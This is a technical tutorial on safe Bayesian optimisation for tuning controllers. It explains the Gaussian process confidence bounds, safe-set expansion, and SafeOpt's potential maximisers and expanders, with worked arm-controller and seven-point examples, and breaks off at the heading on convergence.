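# Choosing between potential maximisers and safe-set expanders in safe Bayesian optimisation

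## The task, and the model it rests on

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting of a system when trials are slow or expensive, or wear down the equipment. It fits a probability model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next setting to try. Engineers use it to tune controllers and robots. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies on real hardware and dated the first such use to 2007, when a team optimised a robot's gait. Standard Bayesian optimisation may try any setting, including ones that break the machine.

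Safe Bayesian optimisation removes that freedom. It starts from one or more settings already known to be safe, and may then try only settings it can certify as safe from the trials so far. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in this form and proposed the SafeOpt algorithm to solve it. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) still calls SafeOpt arguably the most popular algorithm of its kind.

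A trial in such a search can help locate the best setting among those already certified as safe, or it can help certify new ones. Some trials do both, but many do not, and the engineer can run only a few. Safe algorithms differ largely in how they choose between these two aims.

### Two gains and an end stop

One example task is tuning the controller of a motor that swings an arm to commanded positions. The controller has two gains. One sets how hard the motor pushes in proportion to the error, and the other sets how strongly it damps the motion. A setting x is a pair of gains. A trial runs the arm through a fixed sequence of moves with those gains and returns noisy measurements of an objective f(x) and a safety function g(x). The objective is the negative of the average tracking error, so higher is better. The safety function is the clearance between the arm and its mechanical stop at the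 widest point of the swing. If the gains make the loop unstable, the swings grow until the arm hits the stop.

The task is then:

maximise f(x), with g(xₜ) ≥ h at every trial t = 1, 2, 3, …

where the threshold h is the least clearance the engineer will accept. The condition binds every setting tried along the way as well as the final answer. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, separate it for this reason from ordinary feasibility constraints. A sluggish pair of gains may be useless to the customer, but trying it does no harm. Some problems do allow a small budget of failures. Where a crash spoils a run without damaging anything, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend methods that accept a few crashes in exchange for bolder exploration. For the arm the budget is zero.

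Sui and colleagues used the same function for both purposes, so g was f. That suits a medical treatment whose effect must never fall below some level. It suits machines less well because, as Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) pointed out in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a high-gain controller can track closely on average and still overshoot and break its limits. They allowed any number of separate safety functions, whose constraints must all hold at once, though the arm needs only one such function.

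The search needs a safe seed, a pair of gains known to be safe beforehand. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's experience can often supply one, though it usually performs poorly. The search must also assume that similar gains behave similarly, since otherwise the engineer could learn nothing about untested gains from earlier trials. The Gaussian process quantifies this second assumption.

### The Gaussian process

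A Gaussian process (GP) treats the value of the unknown function at each setting as a random variable, and the values at any finite collection of settings jointly follow a normal distribution. Before the first trial the usual choice of mean is zero everywhere. The important ingredient is the kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at x and at x'. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

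k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

The correlation equals 1 when the two settings coincide, 0.88 when they lie half a length scale ℓ apart, 0.61 at one length scale and about 0.01 at three. So ℓ determines how far from a tested setting the result is still informative. The Matérn family of kernels adds a parameter ν, with smaller values giving rougher functions.

After t trials with readings y = (y₁, …, yₜ), the model has this mean and variance at any setting x:

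μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the t × t matrix of kernel values between the settings tried, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of those settings, and I is the identity matrix. The symbol σ alone is the noise level of the measurements, while σ(x) is the model's standard deviation at x. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The standard deviation depends on the settings tried but not on the readings.

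This example uses units in which ℓ = 1 and h = 0, and a noise level of 0.1. If the arm's first run, at the seed, gives a clearance reading of 1.5, the model for g then has mean 1.49 and standard deviation 0.10 at the seed. The mean and standard deviation are 1.31 and 0.48 half a unit away, and 0.90 and 0.80 one unit away. Far from the seed, they return to their values before the trial, 0 and 1. A second GP models f in the same way from the tracking errors.

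### How wide the interval must be

The confidence interval at x runs from l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) to u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), so its width is w(x) = 2βσ(x). Safety depends on β. A 95% interval for one normal variable needs a β of about 2, but the search uses the intervals at thousands of settings after every trial, and one lower bound that is too high can wreck the arm. Fiedler and colleagues therefore require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside its interval at every setting and after every trial simultaneously. This probability is over the measurement noise, because the arm's clearance under given gains is a fixed physical fact rather than a random draw from a GP.

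The choice of β most common in the analysis of these algorithms comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*:

β = B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel. The functions considered are weighted sums of kernel bumps, Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 1.5 has norm 1.5, and a function that rises and falls steeply within one length scale has a much larger norm than a gentle one of the same height. B appears in the formula even if the measurements are perfect. The proof splits the error of the mean into a part due to the gaps between trials, which is at most Bσ(x), and a part due to noise, which the square root covers.

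The model assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with level σ, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Most safe algorithms also assume that the noise behaves the same way at all settings. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) state in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that neither assumption holds in many relevant applications. The arm, for example, may well give more erratic readings near instability than when well damped.

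The information capacity γ is the most that the n trials so far could have revealed about the function if they had been placed as informatively as possible. The information gained from any given set of trials is ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K). Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) worked out how fast γ grows with n in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. For two gains, the growth is at most of order (log n)³ under the squared exponential kernel and roughly n^0.55 · log n under a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. Rougher functions leave more to learn from further trials, so β has to keep rising for longer.

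The formula is not very sensitive to the failure probability δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 9.2, and this term is under a square root.

There is some small print. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved their bound for a posterior in which a number slightly above 1 stands in the place of σ². An engineer who puts the real noise variance there, as most would, needs a different version. Fiedler and colleagues give one for any such number λ up to 1, resting on the same theorem:

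β = B + (σ/√λ)·√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ))

This form also replaces γ, which is awkward to compute, with a quantity calculated directly from the trials. For the arm after its first run, with λ = σ², B = 2 and δ = 0.05, it gives β = 5.26. The bound in the original SafeOpt analysis was far looser, β = √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)), where B instead bounds the squared norm. At the tenth trial, with γ = 5, δ = 0.05 and a noise level of 1, it gives about 470, whereas Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives about 6 for a norm of 2. A search with a multiplier of 470 would never leave its seed. Most people who write the software have considered even the newer bounds too cautious and have usually fixed β at 2 or 3, which voids the guarantee.

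The weakest part of the model is B, the assumed bound on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting B too high makes the search overcautious, while setting it too low may let unsafe trials through. Tokmak and colleagues (2026) call a tight bound on the norm "notoriously difficult" to obtain in practice. An engineer can have a feel for how fast clearance falls as gain rises, but hardly anyone has a feel for a norm in a function space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses data to compute an estimate that exceeds the norm with a stated probability. This replaces the guess about B with assumptions about how to generate plausible functions.

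We can also avoid B by assuming that the function is a random draw from the GP. Srinivas and colleagues show that, on a finite grid D, β = √(2 log(|D|t²π²/6δ)) is then enough, which is about 5.6 for a grid of 2,500 settings at the tenth trial with δ = 0.05. This assumption is not weaker than bounding the norm by B. A draw from a GP with one of the usual kernels is almost surely so rough that its norm is infinite, so neither guarantee contains the other.

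### How the safe set grows

The safe set S begins as the seed. One way to add to it is to read off the lower bound of the GP and certify every setting x' with l(x') ≥ h. The other uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast g can change per unit of distance d. If x is already in S, then x' joins it when

l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

In words, the worst plausible clearance at x, minus the most it could drop between x and x', must still be enough.

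For the arm, both rules can use the same assumptions, because a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant. With the squared exponential kernel, we can use L = B/ℓ, which is 2 here. After the first run, with β = 5.26, the lower bound at the seed is 0.96, so the Lipschitz rule certifies every pair of gains within 0.48 of the seed. The GP lower bound alone certifies only those within 0.26, because the standard deviation rises quickly with distance and β multiplies it. With the customary β = 2, both rules would reach about 0.65 after the same run, which creates a strong temptation to lower β.

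After several trials, the GP bound has an advantage over the Lipschitz rule because it uses all the readings together and can establish a trend from them. The Lipschitz rule works outwards from one certified setting at a time. Sui and colleagues noted that an algorithm may accept a setting that passes either test, or may drop the Lipschitz test by setting L = ∞. Roboticists have mostly dropped it. Fiedler and colleagues think this wasteful, because engineers can interpret a limit on the rate of change and sometimes defend it from knowledge of the machine. They have a point about interpretation, but the constant is usually as unknown as the norm. Estimating it by experiment does not solve the problem, because those experiments would also have to be safe.

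A new trial can reduce the lower bound l(x) at some setting, because the mean there falls or because β rises, and a certified setting could then lose its certificate. SafeOpt prevents this by intersecting each new interval with all earlier ones, so that l(x) never falls, u(x) never rises and S never shrinks. The intersection is valid if every interval is valid.

### The best that a safe search can reach

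Suppose the search has learned g everywhere in some safe set S, up to an error of ε, which noise always leaves. The settings it could then certify by the Lipschitz rule are

R(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x') − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' in S}

Sui and colleagues call R the one-step reachability operator. Applying it to the seed adds a first ring of new settings, and each further application adds another. On a finite grid, the set eventually stops growing. This final set is the closure of the operator on the seed, or the reachable set. The target of a safe search is the reachable optimum, the highest value of f in this set.

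If ε = 0.1 for the arm and the true clearance at the seed is 1.5, the first step reaches 0.7. Steps get shorter as the clearance falls, and on a grid with 0.05 spacing they end at settings whose clearance is below 0.2. Some gains just beyond those settings are safe but will never be certified.

The larger loss occurs if the arm has a second stable region at much higher gains, with better tracking, and a band of unstable gains lies between the two. The search cannot run trials in the band, and its safe trials cannot establish that the gains beyond it are safe. Any safe method has this limit, even without noise. Imagine another machine whose clearance matches the arm's exactly throughout the reachable set but falls away from there at the steepest rate that L allows. By the definition of the closure, every setting outside the reachable set is unsafe on that machine. No sequence of safe trials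 can tell the two machines apart, so a method guaranteed to find the global maximum on the first would have to risk an unsafe trial on the second.

The argument assumes that L is all that is known about g. A GP lower bound can add information, and may certify settings outside the Lipschitz closure. Sui and colleagues could still prove convergence when both tests are used, but with a worse bound on the number of trials, which scales with the size of the whole grid instead of the reachable set.

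### GP-UCB, and what safety adds to exploration

The natural baseline ignores safety. GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, tries whichever setting has the highest upper bound on the objective:

next x = the setting that maximises μ(x) + βσ(x)

Srinivas and colleagues explain the sum as a compromise. Always trying the setting with the largest σ(x) gives the most information about f overall, but it uses trials on regions that cannot contain the maximum. Always trying the setting with the largest μ(x) settles too early on a local peak. The sum favours settings that are either promising or unexplored. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, under this rule, the average shortfall from the global maximum tends to zero.

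On the arm, GP-UCB would tend to try corners of the gain space far from every previous trial, where the interval for f is widest, and some of those corners are unstable. Sui and colleagues saw GP-UCB make similarly unsafe trials in their experiments. In a test on film ratings, where safe meant at or above the average rating, they started from a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* full marks. GP-UCB's fourth pick was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. GP-UCB also made unsafe trials on random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, where it ended up with better values than the reachable optimum, as expected of a method that can cross the unsafe band.

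Sui and colleagues also tested Safe-UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule only inside the safe set. It very rarely made an unsafe trial, but on the random functions it did worse on average than SafeOpt because it got stuck in some runs. In those runs, the settings at the edge of the safe set had values only slightly above the threshold, so Safe-UCB didn't try them and never gathered enough data there to certify the settings beyond them as safe.

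In ordinary optimisation, exploration reduces uncertainty about where the maximum is, and any setting can be tried at any time. Under a safety constraint, exploration also determines which settings may be tried at all. A pair of gains that certainly tracks badly can be worth trying if a good clearance reading there would allow better gains to be certified as safe. No score based on f alone will select such a pair. SafeOpt therefore keeps two lists of certified settings, the potential maximisers M and the expanders G, and chooses its trials from both.

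## How to find the potential maximisers and the expanders

SafeOpt rebuilds both lists before every trial, in five steps:

1. Compute the GP's confidence interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x), at every setting.
2. Intersect it with the interval kept from the previous round. The ends of the overlap are l(x) and u(x).
3. Add to S every setting that the new lower bounds certify as safe.
4. Find the potential maximisers M within S.
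5. Find the expanders G within S.

The algorithm then picks one setting from M or G, the engineer runs the trial, and the next round begins. The arm's objective f and safety function g differ, so the algorithm needs a set of intervals for each. It uses the intervals for g to find the safe set and the expanders, and the intervals for f to find the potential maximisers.

### Updating the intervals and the safe set

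Before the first trial, the engineer knows only that the seed is safe, so the interval for g is [h, ∞) at the seed and the whole real line at every other setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) gives pseudocode for a later algorithm with the same safe-set update, and there the intervals for f start as the whole real line everywhere, even at the seed. In the first round, the lower bound on g at the seed is exactly h, which leaves no margin for classing any neighbour as safe. S therefore contains only the seed, and the first trial has to take place there.

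The intersection starts to matter in later rounds. Suppose the kept interval for clearance at some pair of gains is [0.05, 1.3], and after the next trial the GP gives [−0.1, 1.0]. The overlap is [0.05, 1.0], with its upper end from the new interval and its lower end from the earlier one. The lower end of the GP interval alone would be below the threshold of 0.

Whenever all the intervals hold, their overlap holds too, so an empty overlap would mean that at least one interval was wrong.

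Step 3 uses the Lipschitz rule from the previous section. Under this rule, every setting inside a ball of radius (l(x) − h)/L around a certified setting x is safe. After the arm's first run, with β = 5.26 and L = 2, the ball around the seed has a radius of 0.48.

A setting can belong to S even if its own lower bound is below h. After the first run, the GP interval for a pair of gains 0.4 away from the arm's seed goes from −0.71 to 3.45. The pair is still in S, because the lower bound at the seed is 0.96 and the clearance can drop by at most 0.8 between the seed and the pair. It also stays in S in later rounds, because the lower bound at the seed never falls. A program that rebuilt S each round by keeping only settings with l(x) ≥ h would wrongly remove this pair.

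The original pseudocode, by Sui and colleagues, has a small gap. It recomputes intervals only for settings already in S, so a setting that joins S in the current round has no proper interval when the algorithm builds M and G. The simplest repair is to recompute the intervals over the whole domain, as Fiedler and colleagues do in their version.

### The two tests

A potential maximiser is a safe setting that could still turn out to be the best one in S:

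M = {x in S : u(x) ≥ max l(x') over all x' in S}

Both bounds are bounds on f. The right-hand side is the highest value that f is already guaranteed to reach somewhere in S. If the upper bound at x is below that value, x cannot be the best setting. M is never empty, because the setting with the highest lower bound has an upper bound at least as high.

The maximum must include only settings in S. An uncertified pair of gains near the edge of S might have a high lower bound on tracking performance, and including it in the maximum could eliminate every pair that the engineer is allowed to use. This restriction makes no difference when f is also the safety function and S is the set of settings with l(x) ≥ h, because every setting outside S then has a lower bound below h.

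An expander is a safe setting from which S could still grow. The definition first counts the outside settings that x might certify:

gₜ(x) = the number of settings x' outside S with u(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

G = {x in S : gₜ(x) > 0}

The bounds are now on the safety function g. (The count gₜ is standard notation and is unrelated to g.) The inequality is the Lipschitz rule with u(x) in place of l(x), so every certified setting x has a second, larger ball with radius (u(x) − h)/L. The setting is an expander if this larger ball contains any setting outside S, so a program only needs to compare the radius with the distance from x to the nearest setting outside S.

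For the arm's seed after the first run, u(x) is 2.01 and the larger ball has a radius of 1.00, beyond the edge of S at 0.48. The other settings in S have higher upper bounds and are closer to the edge, so at this stage every certified pair of gains is an expander.

SafeOpt checks only whether the count is positive, so a setting that could add one neighbour to the safe set and a setting that could add fifty are both expanders. The values of f at those neighbours don't affect this classification.

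### Seven points on a line

A small example with seven settings, numbered 0 to 6 and one unit apart, shows how the tests work. The objective is also the safety function, with h = 0 and L = 1. The safe set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, so only 0 and 6 are outside it.

The first step is to check that S is up to date. Point 5 comes closest to certifying a point outside S, but subtracting the distance of 1 to point 6 from its lower bound of 0.3 gives −0.7, which is too low to certify point 6. The other four points fall further short, so S does not change.

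To be in M, the set of potential maximisers, a point needs an upper bound of at least 1.5, which is the highest lower bound in S (at point 3). To be in G, the set of expanders, a point needs an upper bound at least as large as its distance to point 0 or to point 6.

| Point | Interval | Is u ≥ 1.5? | u minus distance to 0 | u minus distance to 6 | Member of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.2, 1.0] | no | 1.0 − 1 = 0 | 1.0 − 5 = −4.0 | G |
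| 2 | [0.2, 1.45] | no | 1.45 − 2 = −0.55 | 1.45 − 4 = −2.55 | neither |
| 3 | [1.5, 1.9] | yes | 1.9 − 3 = −1.1 | 1.9 − 3 = −1.1 | M |
| 4 | [1.0, 1.8] | yes | 1.8 − 4 = −2.2 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | M |
| 5 | [0.3, 1.4] | no | 1.4 − 5 = −3.6 | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | G |

So M = {3, 4} and G = {1, 5}.

Point 2 is in neither set. Its value cannot exceed 1.45, and point 3 is already guaranteed to be better than that. Even a value of 1.45 would not certify point 0, two units away. Yet point 2 has the widest interval of the five, at 1.25, so an algorithm that always tried the most uncertain safe setting would try it next and learn nothing about the best setting or the edge of S. Berkenkamp and colleagues give this as the reason for building M and G, because sampling the most uncertain setting in the whole of S means learning the entire function, including the parts that don't matter.

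A point can also be in both sets. If the upper bound at point 4 were 2.1 instead of 1.8, point 4 would still be a potential maximiser, and 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 would make it an expander too. Being in one set does not determine whether x is in the other, because membership of M depends on how x compares with the best guaranteed value and membership of G depends on how far x is from the edge of S. When f and g are separate functions, the two tests also use different measurements. A pair of gains for the arm might be a potential maximiser because its tracking error is still uncertain, even though its clearance is known almost exactly and is too small to certify any new points.

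Point 1 is in G only because of a tie. Sui and colleagues define the count with ≥, which admits point 1 at exactly 0. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a strict inequality, which would exclude it and leave G = {5}. Excluding point 1 loses nothing in practice here, because certifying point 0 would require the lower bound at point 1 to rise to its upper bound of 1.0. With noisy measurements, the two bounds do not meet in any finite number of trials.

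### Why safety uses the lower bound and the other tests use the upper bound

The safety test uses the worst value in the interval and the steepest possible fall from there, while the tests for M and G use the best value in the interval. They differ because wrongly including a setting in S can wreck the arm. A setting wrongly included in M or G can waste some trials, but those trials also correct the mistake by lowering the setting's upper bound.

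Mistakes in the other direction would be worse. Suppose the test for M compared the middle of each interval with 1.5. Point 4 has a midpoint of 1.4 and would drop out, although its true value might be 1.8 and the true value at point 3 might be only 1.5. The search could then settle on point 3 and never find out. With upper bounds this cannot happen while the intervals hold. If x* is the best setting in S, then for every other x' in S

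u(x*) ≥ f(x*) ≥ f(x') ≥ l(x')

so x* is always in M. The test is optimistic about the candidate and pessimistic about its rivals, and it needs to be both.

The argument for G is similar. If the true value g(x) is high enough to certify a setting outside the safe set, then u(x) is at least as high, so x is in G. A version of G with lower bounds would be useless, since step 3 has already added the settings that the lower bounds certify.

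The definition of G is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the true value at x is at the top of the interval, and that the search will learn this value exactly. A single noisy reading cannot raise l(x) all the way to u(x), which is why Sui and colleagues, in the original SafeOpt paper, describe expanders as settings that may enlarge S "upon potentially repeated selection". An expander may need several trials to enlarge S, and often fails to enlarge it at all.

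Because M and G only choose among settings in S, errors in their upper bounds can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one. Fiedler and colleagues built an algorithm on this separation and called it LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. After a reading y at x, LoSBO adds every x' with

y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

where E is the largest error that the noise can ever cause. If the arm gives a reading of 1.5 at the seed and E is 0.3, this certifies all gains within 0.6. The GP intervals still determine M and G, but they no longer have any say over S. The engineer can then tune β freely to get better exploration, and the machine stays safe as long as L and E are right. The price is that the convergence proof for SafeOpt no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are pathological cases in which LoSBO fails to explore properly, though they saw none in their experiments.

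### Finding expanders without a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz test for G is cheap and easy to check by hand, but it needs L. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, regarded L as one more number to tune and replaced it with the GP's own predictions. S becomes the set of all settings with l(x) ≥ h, and the definition of M stays the same. For G they used a hypothetical measurement:

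1. Take a setting x in S and pretend that a trial there gave exactly u(x), with no noise.
2. Refit the GP with this artificial reading added to the real ones.
3. Compute the new lower bounds outside S. If any of them is at least h, then x is an expander.
4. Delete the artificial reading and go on to the next x.

The refit has a simple form. Let ρ be the correlation between the values at x and x' under the GP, given the real data so far. The artificial reading is βσ(x) above the mean at x, which raises the mean at x' by ρβσ(x'). It also reduces the standard deviation at x' from σ(x') to σ(x')√(1 − ρ²). The new lower bound at x' is therefore

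μ(x') + βσ(x')·(ρ − √(1 − ρ²))

The new lower bound at x' depends on the correlation ρ, whereas the Lipschitz test uses distance. When ρ = 0, the artificial reading has no effect and the new lower bound equals the old one. When ρ = 1, it equals the old upper bound. When ρ is about 0.71, the bracket is zero and the new lower bound equals the old mean. So if the old mean at x' is already above the threshold, any certified setting with a correlation of about 0.71 or more to x' is an expander.

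The arm example shows roughly how optimistic this test is. With the usual β = 2, S extends about 0.65 from the seed after the first run. At a setting 0.6 from the seed, the interval for clearance is 0.13 to 2.35. An artificial reading at the top of that interval, 2.35, would certify gains as far as 1.75 from the seed in the same direction, while a noiseless reading equal to the mean, 1.24, would certify them only as far as 1.17.

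#### What it costs to compute

The Lipschitz test compares one number per certified setting with a distance. The hypothetical-measurement test needs a separate refit for every setting in S, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that each refit requires inverting the kernel matrix again. The formula above avoids the inversions but still requires a correlation for every pair of settings with one inside S and one outside. The quadrotor experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues used a grid of 10,000 settings, each a pair of gains. If a quarter of the grid is in S, there are almost 19 million pairs of settings to check before each trial. The researchers skipped most of this work by testing only settings that SafeOpt could pick next.

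#### What the theory loses

The search can be safe without using the Lipschitz constant L. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved, in their paper on separate safety functions, that if the intervals hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, then all trials are safe with at least that probability. This follows almost immediately, because when the intervals hold, the true value is never below the lower bound, and the search only tries the seed and settings whose lower bound is at least h.

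Without L, the guarantee of full exploration is lost. They say it is "difficult to prove", and the original proof shows why. Suppose some x' outside S is reachable, meaning that some x in S satisfies g(x) − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ h. Then x is in G, because u(x) is at least g(x). After enough trials, every interval in G is at most ε wide, so l(x) is at least g(x) − ε. The Lipschitz rule then certifies x' as safe. S must keep growing in this way until it contains the whole reachable set.

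Without the Lipschitz constant L, the last step fails because an accurate value at x doesn't guarantee a fixed lower bound on the value at x'. The lower bound at x' instead depends on the kernel and on β, and it may stay below the safety threshold h however accurate the estimate at x is.

This can happen to the arm. Suppose the grid of gains has a spacing of 0.3, the clearance readings at the seed average 1.5, and β follows the rigorous formula, starting from 5.26. After the first run, the Lipschitz rule certifies gains within 0.48 of the seed, which includes its neighbours. The GP bound alone reaches only 0.26 from the seed after that run. More runs at the seed barely help, because β rises as the standard deviation falls, and the bound never reaches beyond about 0.27. The hypothetical-measurement test lists the seed as an expander at first, but after about eight runs the seed's upper bound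 has dropped too far for it to stay in G. The search then ends at the seed, even though gains 0.3 away are safe.

A finer grid would fix this case. So would setting β = 2, but that would lose the safety guarantee. An engineer who can justify a value of L can also use both safety tests and keep the Lipschitz test for G. The proof then still holds, with the weaker bound on the number of trials described in the previous section.

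### How the sets change during a run

Sui and colleagues divide a run of SafeOpt into stages. S stays constant during a stage, which may last for several trials, and a new stage starts when S grows.

Within a stage, M and G can only shrink, because the intersected intervals can only narrow. For M, the value to beat can only rise, while the candidates' upper bounds can only fall. For G, each count gₜ(x) can only fall, because u(x) cannot rise and the settings outside the safe set stay the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved the same for their version with separate safety functions. The convergence argument needs this property, since otherwise new candidates could keep appearing and the widest interval might never reach ε.

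Suppose the next trial in the seven-point example is at point 5 and doesn't change the intervals at the other certified points. A low reading might narrow the interval at 5 from [0.3, 1.4] to [0.4, 0.9]. Then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so point 5 is no longer an expander. G shrinks to {1}, while S and M stay the same.

A good reading might instead narrow the interval at 5 to [1.05, 1.3]. Then 1.05 − 1 = 0.05, so point 6 joins S. If the GP's interval at 6 is [−0.3, 1.7], its upper bound exceeds 1.5 and M grows to {3, 4, 6}. G shrinks to {1} in this case too, but only because the line ends at 6. If there were a point 7, point 6 would be an expander, since 1.7 − 1 = 0.7, and point 5 would be too far from point 7 to remain one, so G would be {1, 6}.

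Both sets can therefore grow again when S does, but only by gaining newly certified settings. Once a setting in S is not in M, it can never enter M later, because a larger S can only raise the value it has to beat. The same is true of G, because a larger S leaves fewer settings outside S to certify. Point 2 in the example is in neither set, so SafeOpt will never try it.

Expanding the safe set can remove settings from M as well as add them. Berkenkamp and colleagues illustrate their version without L on a function of one variable with a local peak near the seed and a higher one further away. After five trials, the search had found the local peak, and M consisted of settings around it. By the thirteenth trial, the safe set had reached the higher peak. The lower bounds there were above every upper bound at the local peak, so M no longer contained any of its earlier members. The search did not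 have to locate the top of the local peak precisely to discard it.

The rules against settings returning depend on intersecting the intervals. For practical use, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped both the intersection and L, and took l(x) and u(x) from the latest GP. An unexpectedly low reading can then remove a certified setting from S, and a high one can return a discarded setting to M. They define S to include the seed, so the search always has at least one safe setting to try.

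## Choosing the most uncertain point from the two sets

Once SafeOpt has found M and G, it has to pick one setting to try. Sui and colleagues take the setting with the widest confidence interval on either list:

next x = the setting in M ∪ G that maximises w(x) = u(x) − l(x)

The rule does not fix how many points come from each set or when to switch between them. Tokmak and colleagues used it unchanged in their 2025 algorithm for different kinds of noise.

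In the seven-point example, M = {3, 4} and G = {1, 5}. The widths are 0.8 at point 1, 0.4 at point 3, 0.8 at point 4 and 1.1 at point 5, so SafeOpt tries point 5. Two simpler rules choose differently from the same intervals:

| Rule | Candidates | Score | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | M ∪ G = {1, 3, 4, 5} | width | point 5 (1.1) |
| Uncertainty sampling | all of S | width | point 2 (1.25) |
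| Safe-UCB | all of S | upper bound on f | point 3 (1.9) |

Uncertainty sampling picks point 2, which is on neither list. A trial there would narrow the intervals at points 1 and 3 a little, because neighbouring points are correlated, but testing either of those points directly would narrow its interval more.

Point 2 would be a sensible choice if the goal were to learn about the system safely rather than find its best setting. Schreiter and colleagues (2015) had that goal in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and tested their method on balancing an inverted pendulum. They chose trials by differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a normal distribution, it equals ½ log(2πeσ²(x)), so the setting with the highest entropy is the one with the largest σ(x). SafeOpt applies much the same criterion, but only to potential maximisers and safe-set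 expanders.

Safe-UCB selects point 3, which already has the best guaranteed value. This is a reasonable way to look for the maximum among the five certified points, but it does not help certify a sixth.

### What happens after the trial at point 5

If a good reading at point 5 certifies point 6 as safe, SafeOpt tries point 6 next, because it is then a potential maximiser with a width of 2.0, far larger than any other candidate's.

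If a poor reading removes point 5 from G, the widest remaining intervals are at points 1 and 4, which tie at 0.8. Point 1 is in G by the narrowest possible margin, so any trial there that lowers its upper bound will remove it. G is then empty, and SafeOpt uses its remaining trials to compare points 3 and 4.

An unclear reading might narrow the interval at point 5 from [0.3, 1.4] to [0.6, 1.2]. Point 5 is then still an expander, but its interval is only 0.6 wide, so SafeOpt moves on to point 1 or point 4. It returns to point 5 only when the other candidates' intervals have narrowed below 0.6 or those candidates have dropped off their lists. The search therefore alternates between expanding and optimising without an explicit rule for switching.

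### Why one width can serve both aims

For potential maximisers, the width limits how wrong the final answer can be. Let x* be the best setting in S and x̂ the setting with the highest lower bound on f, which is the one SafeOpt returns. If every interval in M is at most ε wide, then

f(x*) ≤ u(x*) ≤ l(x*) + ε ≤ l(x̂) + ε ≤ f(x̂) + ε

so x̂ is within ε of the best.

For an expander, the lower bound can rise by at most the width of the interval. The lower bound at point 5 starts at 0.3 and must reach 1.0 to certify point 6, which is possible only because the interval extends to 1.4. Once every interval in G is at most ε wide, the lower bounds are within ε of the true values, and S contains every point that the Lipschitz rule could certify from values known to that accuracy.

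So the same ε works for both lists. But the width is only a rough guide to how useful a trial would be, because it doesn't reflect how many settings an expander might certify as safe or whether any of them could be good. Later algorithms try to account for this.

When the objective and the safety function differ, each setting has more than one interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues take the widest of them:

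next x = the setting in M ∪ G that maximises max(w_f(x), w_g(x))

For the arm, this compares a width in tracking error with a width in clearance, which makes sense only if the two are on comparable scales.

Apart from the effect of intersecting the intervals, the widest interval is the one with the largest σ(x), which does not depend on the readings. The readings affect the choice mainly by determining which settings belong to M and G. A disappointing reading at one pair of gains does not lower the priority of neighbouring pairs until it removes them from M or G.

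### Why early trials tend to fall on the edge

The GP's uncertainty is lowest near settings already tried. After the first trial, at the seed, the intervals widen with distance in every direction, so the widest ones in S are at its edge.

After the arm's first run, with β = 5.26, the interval for clearance is 1.05 wide at the seed and about 4.9 wide at the edge of S, 0.48 away. Every certified pair of gains is an expander at this stage, so the second run is at the edge. If the GP for f uses the same kernel, all directions from the seed tie, so the rule doesn't favour those where tracking might improve.

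Berkenkamp and colleagues report that, for many common kernels, the algorithm explores almost exclusively at first. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the expanders as the most uncertain points, which naturally lie near the boundary of the safe region. Expanders tend to be the most uncertain points, but their definition does not require it, and in the seven-point example the most uncertain safe point is not an expander.

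When readings at the edge of the safe set come close to the safety threshold, the upper bounds there become too low to certify any further settings. The settings at the edge then leave G, and more of the widest remaining intervals belong to potential maximisers.

Berkenkamp and colleagues saw this sequence when they tuned two gains of a quadrotor that had to move sideways by one metre. They fixed β at 2 and ran 30 trials. The first three used gains close to the starting pair, while the safe set was still small. Later trials sampled coarsely over a wider area to expand the set, and the search then sampled more finely around the best gains. No trial fell below the safety threshold. This was a single run on a fairly simple problem, whose performance function they expected to be roughly quadratic, so it shows how the rule behaves but gives little evidence of how it compares with others.

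### The convergence theorem

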